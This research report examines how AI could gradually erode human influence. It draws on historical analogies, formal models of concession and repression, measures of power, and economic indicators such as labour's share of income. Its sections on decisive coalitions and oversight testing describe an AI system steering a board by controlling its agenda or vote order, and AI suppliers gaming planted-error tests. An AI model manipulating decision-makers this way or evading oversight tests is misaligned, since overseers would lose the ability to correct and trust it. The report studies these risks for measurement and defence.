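In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, and their members dominated the House of Lords, the officer corps and the cabinet. Within about fifty years they had lost control of the state, although nobody had confiscated their estates. Duvenaud compares them to future owners of AI companies, and the case is also on Douglas's list.

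The British state came to need its landed elite less in several ways. From 1870 it opened the civil service to competitive examination, and in 1871 it stopped rich men from buying army commissions. Industry and trade generated most of the new wealth, and cheap American grain cut farm rents from the late 1870s. The Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to more men who owned no land. In 1911 the Lords lost their veto over budgets and could only delay most other laws.

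This supports one part of the warning, that legal ownership does not secure political influence when the source of wealth moves elsewhere. But other parts of the history fit Duvenaud's argument less well. Many aristocrats shared in the new wealth because they owned coal seams or land in growing cities. They also had decades to adapt, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until 1999.

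More importantly, the landowners lost power to other people. Factory owners, clerks and miners wanted power, and they could strike, vote and pay taxes. The landowners conceded reform in 1832 partly because they feared revolution. Their decline therefore also supports the dependence claim, because other people gained influence when the country needed them. Anyone who uses this history to predict that AI's owners will lose power has to explain who or what would press for that power, as the middle class once did. AI systems that pursue goals of their own could, and so could the managers who run them on the owners' behalf. If neither does, the owners might keep control far longer than the landowners did.

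### Soldiers and votes

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states extended political rights because they needed motivated soldiers from the whole population, and Duvenaud argues similarly about armies and production. The evidence from Britain seems mixed. It introduced conscription in 1916 and gave almost all adult men the vote in 1918, but the same act gave the vote to many women over thirty, and the campaigns for both reforms began long before the war.

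The idea is easier to illustrate than to test, because the countries that raised mass armies were also building factories, schools and trade unions. Many governments, including the Soviet Union's, have conscripted millions without giving them a meaningful vote. The nearest thing to an estimate in Ross's data is evidence against the argument. Between 1985 and 1995, states with a larger share of their labour force in the military became less democratic, other things equal. But these were mostly not armies of citizens fighting a foreign war, and some existed to control the population.

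The dependence claim is more convincing here if it is about the risk of disobedience rather than rulers' gratitude. A government that doubts its soldiers will shoot is limited in what it can do in its own cities, even if it never grants anybody a vote.

### When does a ruler concede?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a formal model to explain why Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. In their model, the poor revolt if the share of output they would capture is larger than what they have now, so elites who want to avoid revolution must make concessions.

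A simplified version, with the option of a crackdown added, shows what depends on people's productivity. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. Ordinary people produce and keep w units, and the rulers have the rest. A revolt succeeds with probability q and destroys D units, after which people divide what is left; if it fails they get nothing. People stay at home only if their income plus any concession T is at least as good as the gamble, so the smallest concession that prevents a revolt is

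T = q(100 − D) − w.

The rulers can refuse and crack down instead. This costs them k units for police and soldiers, plus s units for each unit that people produce, since people under curfew work less and pay less tax. The rulers concede if T is no larger than k + sw. Putting the two together gives the central condition:

q(100 − D) ≤ k + (1 + s)w.

Suppose q = 0.8 and D = 25, so a revolt is worth 60 units to the people on average. Suppose also that k = 10 and s = 0.3. If people produce 50 units, the rulers can keep the peace by conceding 10, whereas a crackdown would lose them 25. The rulers therefore concede, and people end up with 60.

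Suppose machines take over the work, so that total output stays at 100 while people's own production falls towards zero. People then have less to lose and demand more, so the necessary concession rises to 60. The cost of a crackdown falls to 10, because there is no work left to disrupt. The rulers therefore switch from concession to repression. With these numbers, they switch once people produce less than about 38 units, well before people's production reaches zero.

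The cost of a crackdown also matters. If it were 70 units, because soldiers refused orders or foreign governments imposed sanctions, the rulers would pay the full 60 even when people produced nothing. People would be as well off as before, living entirely on transfers. But if automated surveillance cut q, the chance of a successful revolt, to one in ten, a revolt would be worth only 7.5 units, and people who produced nothing could extract at most that. In this model, then, replacing the workers is enough to bring on repression if a crackdown costs little. If it costs a lot because soldiers and police might refuse orders, people keep their leverage until AI replaces the soldiers and police too. Automating a country's offices while keeping a human police force would make the country safer only to the extent that the police might refuse orders.

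Acemoglu and Robinson focused on whether people can trust a ruler's promises. A ruler who pays people during unrest can stop paying once it ends. People who expect this will not settle for money, so the elite gives them the vote, which is harder to take back. Applied to AI, this suggests that citizens might have their best chance to bargain while firms and governments still need them, and that they should ask for institutions rather than payments. But the model assumes that votes are hard to withdraw, so it can't settle the dispute over how far votes bind a government that no longer fears or needs its voters.

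Real rulers also care about things other than income, such as religion, reputation and their relatives' opinion of them. Leaving these out makes the model easy to solve, but it also builds in the pessimistic conclusion that people get only what they can force out of their rulers. The Gulf states' welfare benefits look more generous than that, though their rulers may also be paying to prevent unrest.

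### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI differs from oil in ways that make the warning look stronger than the oil evidence alone suggests. Every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, and most have needed foreign customers, whose governments can sometimes press for reform or impose sanctions. When oil prices fall, a government may have to rely on taxpayers again, which may be part of what happened in Jordan when its outside income shrank. AI revenue could be steadier, and much of it could come from inside the country.

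The analogy with oil states looks weaker because a rentier state, as Beblawi defines it, collects the rents directly, but the profits from automation would go first to AI companies. The oil industry worked in a similar way before the 1970s, a period for which Andersen and Ross found no effect of oil on democracy. A government that has to tax powerful companies might depend on them rather than on its citizens. The seven oil companies and their shareholders were foreign, whereas AI companies could lobby their own governments and fund politicians at home. Rentier theory covers little of that situation, and research on corporate influence may be a better guide to it.

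Iran shows how much an oil state could still depend on its people. In the 1970s the Shah spent much of his enormous oil revenue on his armed forces, as Theda Skocpol noted. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. Conscripts began to desert, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the regime fell. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, the protesters would have had no strike or desertions to help them.

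## Can human influence be measured?

The Shah of Iran learned how much his government needed the oil workers only when they went on strike. Researchers who want an earlier warning need indicators, which are quantities they measure repeatedly because they think these track human influence. They also need a definition of influence. A reasonable one is that people influence an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something else. By this definition, a café's customers influence what it sells even if none of them ever complains, because it would sell different drinks if their tastes were different.

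Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every measure has to approximate it. A measure's construct validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. The number of AI licences a ministry buys, for example, is easy to count but has low construct validity as a measure of officials' influence.

### Which groups can settle a decision?

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), by the RAND researchers Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, offers a precise measure of human influence in groups that decide together. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The model is based on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement settles a collective choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and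 Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

On a five-person board that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still 10 minimal coalitions, but only one is all human, so the three remaining people must all agree to get their way without an AI vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway human disenfranchisement. In AI enfranchisement, the board keeps its five people and adds two AI votes. A majority is then four of seven, so there are 35 minimal coalitions, 5 of them all human.

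| Board | What it takes to decide | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Any 3 votes | 10 | 10 |
| Three people and two AI systems | Any 3 votes | 10 | 1 |
| Five people and two AI systems | Any 4 votes | 35 | 5 |
| Five people, plus an AI system with a veto | 3 people and the AI system | 10 | 0 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the options | Any 3 votes | 10 | 10 |

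The number of all-human coalitions gives an earlier warning than the human share of seats. When AI systems replace three of the five people one at a time, the human share of seats falls from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, while the number of all-human coalitions falls from 10 to 4, 1 and 0. The first replacement removes six of the ten coalitions, even though people still hold four of the five seats.

The last row of the table shows no change, although people have lost influence. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as the most subtle of the three, because the people deciding don't know about the options the AI leaves out.

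An AI system could steer the board even if it left nothing out. Suppose a five-member board is choosing between budget plans X, Y and Z. Two members prefer X to Y and Y to Z, two prefer Y to Z and Z to X, and one prefers Z to X and X to Y. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the system puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, plan Z wins. If it starts with Y against Z, plan X wins, and if it starts with Z against X, plan Y wins. As long as the members vote honestly, the system can produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

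A researcher could count agenda control as a kind of vote. The board can adopt a plan only if the AI system puts it forward, so adopting it takes three people and the AI system, as if the system had a veto. But the researcher would have to know that the system controls the agenda, and the board's written rules may not mention it. To find out, the researcher could have staff draw up their own shortlist for one decision in ten, without seeing the AI's, and count how often the board picks an option that the AI left out. Human staff also leave things out, so the researcher would need to compare this with how often the board picks an option that one of two human shortlists left out.

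Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, examined every possible set of voters in bodies such as the United Nations Security Council to measure how easily each body could act. On the five-person board, half of the 32 possible sets of members can pass a motion. The original Security Council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so only 57 of 2,048 sets could pass one, or 2.8%. After the Council grew to 15 members and required nine votes, the figure fell to 2.6%, although the number of minimal coalitions rose from 15 to 210. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a poor guide to how easily a group can act. The AI system with a veto would halve the board's power to act, from 50% to 25%, even though it could not pass anything alone.

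Coleman cautioned that power under the rules helps predict behaviour but is not enough to predict it alone. This also applies to AI voters. Two AI members running on the same model may always vote alike, which nobody could tell from the board's rules. On the board with three people, the two would then need only one person to join them to win a vote, while the people would need all three of their own votes to win without them.

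Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consisted of AI systems, people could not vote to change the rules, because the coalition would decide that too. Boudreaux adds that people might by then lack the skills to take over, and that removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. But a single decisive coalition does not by itself show that humans have lost influence. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and a human dictator is a minimal coalition of one. Researchers watching for the end state would therefore have to record who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

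Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, and suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. The metrics are easiest to apply to boards, courts and legislatures, which have members and a voting rule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority", and an economy or a culture doesn't have one either. The paper also attributes humanity's resilience to its many separate parts, which fail for different reasons. If a thousand boards took advice from the same AI model, they could start to make the same mistakes while each kept all its human coalitions, so no board's count would show the change.

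### How much can one person bring about?

Much of people's influence has nothing to do with voting. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect rewards by trial and error, has measures of what a single agent can achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defined one called POWER, in capitals, to study whether AI systems would tend to acquire power whatever their goals. Applied to a person, the calculation would go like this:

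1. Describe the world as a finite set of states, with the actions the person can take in each and where those actions lead.
2. Invent a goal at random by giving every state a reward.
3. Work out the highest total reward the person could expect from their present state, counting later rewards for less.
4. Do the same for many random goals and take the average.

In symbols, the POWER of a state s is

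POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total from step 3, and R(s) is the reward of the present state, which the person can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later, and E is the average over goals. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

For example, if a person has to choose one of n jobs and keep it for good, and their satisfaction with each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their POWER is the expected satisfaction from the best job, which is n/(n + 1). If there were nine jobs and AI took over six of them, the person's POWER would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, and if AI took over eight, it would fall to 0.5.

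Empowerment, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) traces to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, does without rewards. It measures, in bits, how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much an observer can learn about one from the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A person with four buttons that lead to four different results has 2 bits of empowerment. If the buttons lead to only two different results, they have 1 bit, and if the result is random and doesn't depend on the button, they have none.

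Both measures fit the definition of influence as what would change if people wanted something else, but they can count options that people cannot really use. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, writes that someone isn't particularly empowered if an AI hands them a remote control to the universe but doesn't tell them what the buttons do. If the remote has 100 buttons and each leads permanently to a different world, the holder's POWER is about 0.99, because the formula assumes they will press the best one. Someone pressing at random can expect 0.5, the same as a person with no choice. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper defines a version of POWER for agents that don't always make the best choices, but using it would require a good account of how people choose. *Parametrically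 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems about which outcomes agents tend to pursue beyond optimal agents, but it does not provide a measure of people's usable options.

The measures can also reward options that nobody can use well. A commenter on Krueger's post compared a piano with software that lets the user specify a sound wave directly. The software can make any sound, but the piano is more useful to most musicians. The software nevertheless scores higher on empowerment. Pressing any combination of a piano's 88 keys carries at most 88 bits, ignoring how hard the player strikes them, while one second of single-channel CD-quality sound carries 705,600.

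*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* try to fix some of these problems. They define a person's power as the ability to bring about whatever they might want, allow for people's limited rationality, beliefs and social norms, and add up power across people and over time in a way that favours a fair distribution. The metrics are meant to give an AI system something to maximise, so that it would follow instructions and avoid irreversible changes. Krueger doubts that formal notions of power are necessarily suitable for this, because of the remote control example. The newer metrics would handle that example better because they allow for what people know. But they need a good model of how the world responds to people's actions. The 2026 paper treats training such a model as a separate and difficult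 problem, and nobody has one for a country.

In smaller settings, researchers could ask people to produce twenty specified designs with each of two AI tools and count how many they managed. Such a test would miss relative disempowerment, because a person's score could rise while AI systems gained far more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's empowerment rises along with its own. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it could be, so testing their argument would also require measuring the AI's power and comparing it with people's.

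### Power between groups

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, presented by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, proposes an index of the power that groups of people have over one another, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power as a relation, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For each group's power over each other group, the index would describe the resources A has, the ways A can use them, which of B's actions A can affect and by how much, and what A loses by influencing B and B loses by complying or refusing.

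The hardest dimension to measure is how much A changes the probability that B acts. If a legislature passes the laws AI companies want 60% of the time when they lobby and 20% of the time when they don't, lobbying seems to raise the probability by 40 percentage points. But companies may lobby mostly when they expect to win, in which case the true effect is smaller. The proposed index does not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues have so far completed only the theory, the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow for building indices. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

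A Delphi study can show where experts agree but leave unclear what they mean. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, included "loss of human agency and autonomy" among its risks. The description of that risk covers people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape their lives and becoming mentally enfeebled, which can happen separately. One participant, citing gradual disempowerment, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic mitigations. Those estimates would be hard to check even in hindsight, because another expert could give the same 10% while thinking of a different harm.

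Kim and colleagues measure the power of the groups that shape AI, and they do not count AI systems among those groups. Their index could therefore show power moving from governments to AI companies, which matters for who controls AI, but it could not easily show managers losing control of those companies. If shareholders and executives only approved what their AI systems decided, the technology sector would still look powerful. Kim and colleagues also focus on power that one group actually exercises over another. They note that Dahl's critics added agenda control, which is the power to keep a question from being debated, and the power to shape what people want. They say the framework could be extended to include both. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture will be a source of this power to shape what people want.

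### Does using AI mean losing influence?

Krueger's main objection to many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment is that they measure AI use without distinguishing empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any influence that matters, and many would be glad of the help. He doubts that any measure of adoption will clearly track disempowerment by itself, and suggests also interviewing people who use AI in a given job.

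One way to measure human influence is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, but Krueger thinks that prompting today's AI for pictures is closer to choosing among results. A researcher could ask programmers what their software will do with an unusual input before they run it, and compare those who wrote the code with those who had AI write it. Being able to predict a system is only part of influencing it, though. A prisoner can predict each day without being able to change it, and a company director may not know how an engineer will solve a problem but can still decide which problems the engineer works on.

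Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is cheap, but Boudreaux warns that losing agency might not feel like a loss and could even be a relief. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appear to have acted on the AI's output. Researchers who use self-reports should therefore ask again after people have lived with the results. Even then the answers may mislead. One of Krueger's commenters asked whether the characters in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who are arguably well off but have no power over the machine Minds, are empowered or pets. Most of those characters would probably tell a researcher they were satisfied.

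The most useful of Krueger's suggestions is to send human overseers cases that they should flag and see whether they do. Boudreaux recommends measuring how often people override an AI's recommendations, but that rate can fall either because the AI makes fewer errors or because people catch fewer of them. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch four errors in five, they might override 8% of its recommendations. If they override only 2% five years later, the AI may now be wrong in only 2.5% of cases, with officials still catching four errors in five, or it may be wrong as often as before, with officials catching only one in five. If a researcher plants 100 wrong recommendations, officials will catch about 80 if the AI has improved and about 20 if they have become worse at catching errors.

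Airports already use this method. Software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. An office that adopted it would also need to measure how often officials miss errors made by their human colleagues, for comparison. It would have to track what happened to the cases officials flagged, because, as a commenter on Krueger's post pointed out, oversight can fail when an institution fears liability or responds slowly to a correctly identified problem. The test would still cover only the kinds of error testers thought of. Good results would show that officials can stop a bad decision, but not that they can change what the office is trying to achieve.

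### One score or several indicators?

A single score for human influence would be the easiest result to publicise, but whether it rises or falls can depend on how researchers weight its parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number as shorthand for human agency, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong influence "under the chosen assessment". Somebody would still have to choose the assessment. Suppose researchers score people's influence over the economy, the state and culture, and over ten years the economy score falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the state score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the culture score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights, the overall score falls from 0.60 to 0.57. If culture counts for three fifths of the total and the other two for one fifth each, the overall score rises from 0.56 to 0.62.

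Kim and colleagues defend indices by pointing to their effect on policy. The Human Development Index helped draw attention beyond income to health and education, and American regulators use an index of market concentration when they judge mergers. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a badly built index can mislead, and that reducing power to one number is a known mistake. Their own index would include a profile of each group, a set of figures for each pair of groups and a written report. They don't aim for equal power, since governments should arguably have more say than companies over regulation.

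Several indicators of human influence are better than one, because testing the coupling claim requires a separate record for each societal system. In his list of research projects, Douglas calls for a "representative portfolio of indicators", including some way to account for things that are important but hard to measure. But a researcher with twenty indicators can usually find one that supports what they already believe. Researchers should therefore say in advance which indicators would have to fall, and by how much, before they would conclude that people were losing influence.

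The other danger is that an indicator stops being informative once people have a reason to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy in the 1970s. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of their arrival, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. Companies and officials could game measures of human influence in similar ways. If regulators counted people on boards, a company could keep all its directors and let an AI system write their options. If regulators rewarded a high override rate, officials could overrule the AI on trivial matters. Christiano's warning about a society that gets better at pursuing what it can measure applies here, since AI systems may find such tricks faster than people do.

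Researchers could make gaming harder by pairing indicators that are difficult to improve with the same trick. A company that filled its board with people who approved everything would do well on the number of human directors but badly on the number of planted errors they caught. The testers would have to change the planted cases often and keep them secret from both the staff and the AI supplier, because otherwise the supplier could have its system point them out. The testers would therefore need to be independent of the organisation they test. This may be the main obstacle to testing governments. Douglas notes that governments might have an incentive to reduce human influence, and they could refuse to let anyone run the test.

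## What do the economic and government indicators show?

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the economy through labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. Statistical agencies regularly publish only labour's share of income. For the state, they suggested tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Researchers have data for only some of these indicators, and most of it is American.

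### How far has labour's share of income fallen?

American workers received 52.8% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported in November that the third-quarter share was 53.0%, also a record low, so the bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information.

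Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US income in the third quarter, according to the Commerce Department. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. They used a different data set, but anyone who repeats their claim now has to explain these figures.

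Some economists think the official series exaggerates the fall. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, object to how the bureau treats the self-employed, whose income mixes pay for their work with returns on what they own. Suppose a consultant works 2,000 hours and makes $200,000. The bureau assumes that she pays herself the average hourly compensation of employees, say $50, so it counts $100,000 as labour income and the rest as capital income. If she makes $240,000 the next year for the same hours, and average pay has not changed, the extra $40,000 all counts as capital income, even if she owns almost no capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that the bureau's method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today.

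DiSalvo and York also object to counting income that nobody receives. About 17% of gross income pays for replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and nearly 10% goes to corporate tax and to taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and tariffs. Without these, employees' pay and benefits were 68.3% of income in the second quarter of 2026, close to the 69% of the late 1940s but well below the 75% of the 1970s. DiSalvo and York work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually argues for lower taxes on business, but they use the standard national accounts.

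Shareholders cannot spend depreciation, the money that goes to replacing equipment, so it makes sense to leave it out when comparing them with workers. But gradual disempowerment is also about how much of the economy serves people at all, and leaving out depreciation can hide a fall in that share, especially since AI chips go out of date within a few years. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 50, owners 23 and the government 10 in taxes, while 17 go to replacing equipment. Firms then fill data centres with chips that soon need replacing. Output and taxes stay the same, but replacement now takes 27 units, workers receive 45 and owners 18. Workers' share of gross income has fallen from 50% to 45%, while their share of net income, which excludes taxes and replacement, has risen from 68% to 71%.

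Tax law explains some of the fall in labour's share of income. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein, reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the fall is relabelling. Business owners in fields such as finance and health care changed their firms' legal form, then took as profit what they would otherwise have taken as salary. Bernstein also points out that labour's share used to recover when unemployment was low, but recently it has not.

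None of this shows that AI caused the decline. Most of it happened before firms had generative AI, and *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) described the share as being at a record low "before the AI boom even begins". The share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2025, when it was 53.8% (Fortune, 2026). It fell by 0.8 points over the following year, twice the earlier rate, but it had also fallen by 0.8 points in a single quarter of 2025. The share would have to keep falling at the faster rate for several years to show that the trend had changed.

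The latest figures also illustrate relative disempowerment on a small scale. Labour's share falls when productivity grows faster than real pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation rose 1.0% and productivity rose 2.1%, so the share should have fallen by about 1.1%, from 53.8% to roughly 53.2%; the reported figure was 53.0%. Workers could buy slightly more than a year earlier but received a smaller part of what they produced. This fits the warning's prediction, but it also happens in any year when profits grow faster than wages.

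Labour's share measures how much employers pay for work, so it measures influence only indirectly. It includes the salaries of chief executives, so it can hold steady while most people's bargaining power declines. The median worker's pay, compared with productivity, would better indicate how much firms need ordinary people.

### Why could wages rise before they collapse?

It seems natural to think that if AI were replacing people, their wages would be falling. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model in which this is often wrong. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. The model works as follows:

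1. Producing anything takes many small tasks that differ in complexity, and more of one task is a poor replacement for another.
2. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises over time.
3. At first this helps workers. Machines do the automated tasks cheaply, people concentrate on the rest, and because production cannot do without those tasks, an hour of human work becomes more valuable.
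4. Eventually too many people are competing for too few tasks. Some have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to what a machine would earn for it.

Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh assume in their simulations, output until step 4 is

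Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output. The table uses their starting values (A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1) and holds capital fixed to isolate the effect of automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 82% |
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
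| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

As automation rises from 40% to 60% of tasks, wages rise by about a fifth. At 80%, wages are less than half their peak, although people still do a fifth of the tasks. Labour's share falls in every row until wages reach their lowest point, so in this model it is an earlier warning sign than wages.

Firms would also build more machines as automation advanced, which raises wages because workers are then scarcer relative to capital. What happens to wages therefore depends on whether automation or investment is faster. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

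- In "business as usual", some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step.
- In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year.
- In the "aggressive AGI" scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
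- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

Wages rise in the first years of the baseline AGI scenario, as they do under business as usual, so a few years of rising wages would hardly help to tell the two apart. A wage collapse would also be ambiguous, because it could be the start of either the aggressive scenario or the temporary one.

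Fast wage growth would not be reassuring either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages grow fastest when automation runs at half the speed that would make them collapse. The model assumes that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With their parameter values, long-run wage growth is 2% a year if machines automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and 18% if they automate 9%. Above 9%, investment cannot keep up with automation. Wages grow by only 6% a year when the automation rate is 15%, and they collapse when it is above 18%. If land or minerals are in fixed supply, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. In a version of business as usual where such resources earn a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years.

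These numbers come from a simple model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person, and that the set of basic tasks never changes. Many economists think new technology creates new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that jobs such as writing prompts for AI only combine old tasks in new ways, which is plausible but hard to check. The household in the model also owns all the capital, so a collapse in wages does not make it poor.

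But rising wages would be weak evidence against the displacement claim even if the model were only roughly right. They would be stronger evidence if they kept rising after AI had taken over most of the work in an occupation, or if workers who lost tasks to AI soon found other work at similar pay. American wage growth has not been especially strong anyway. Real hourly compensation fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), before the 1.0% rise reported in November.

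Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, suggests watching research breakthroughs, new products, AI's spread through the economy, and financial markets for signs that AGI is approaching. Share prices and interest rates reflect investors' expectations, so they might move before wages do, but they might also move for no good reason, as they have in many technology booms.

### AI's share of GDP, and the firms that use it

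No statistical agency publishes AI's share of GDP, because national accounts divide income between labour and capital and don't count AI separately. Kulveit and colleagues want AI to be a third category. Its share would be difficult to define even with access to every company's books. Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,000 for a tax return, and AI does half the work at a cost of $5. AI's share is 0.5% if measured by the payment to the supplier, and 50% if measured by the work done. The second number is closer to what the displacement claim is about, but nobody records it.

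The available estimates measure investment. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a White House report which found that AI investment raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That investment would count towards GDP even if the new data centres stood idle. The paper's proposed tax on AI use could also produce a better data series, because cloud companies would have to report how many tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers usually charge) their customers bought. But the same sentence takes a different number of tokens in different models and languages, so the totals would be hard to compare over time.

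The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. These figures are not comparable with earlier ones, because in late 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used in producing goods or services and began asking about AI used in any business function. That change raised the reported share from about 10% to about 17% or 18% without a similar jump in actual use. The survey also counts a law firm where one clerk checks spelling with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its clerks. Krueger's objection to measures of adoption applies here, since the survey does not separate uses that give people more influence from uses that take it away.

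### Young workers in exposed jobs

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to follow employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Irwin and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 16% as a rise in unemployment, but the study measures employment by occupation, and a graduate who could not become a programmer may be working as a teacher.

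These payroll data are the most direct evidence so far that employers need some people less, but there are other possible explanations. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and higher interest rates hurt firms that depend on cheap borrowing. The case that AI is the cause would be stronger if the gap appeared at about the same time in occupations with different hiring histories, such as customer service and accounting, and if it were larger in firms that adopted AI earlier.

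Irwin and colleagues report that experienced workers in these occupations had kept their jobs. If this continues, an employer could still depend on its senior staff while training nobody to replace them, and labour's share and average wages might look normal until those people retired. Entry-level hiring is therefore relevant to the irreversibility claim as well as to displacement, because a firm that had trained no new staff for fifteen years would find it hard to take the work back from AI.

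### Who decides inside firms?

No public data series tracks how many corporate decisions AI makes or how much money it spends without approval. The closest figure is from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work. Anthropic defined the categories and used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but it is weak evidence about typical firms because few are as likely to delegate work to Claude. Even a much higher figure would be compatible with human control, as long as managers could still change the purpose of the research.

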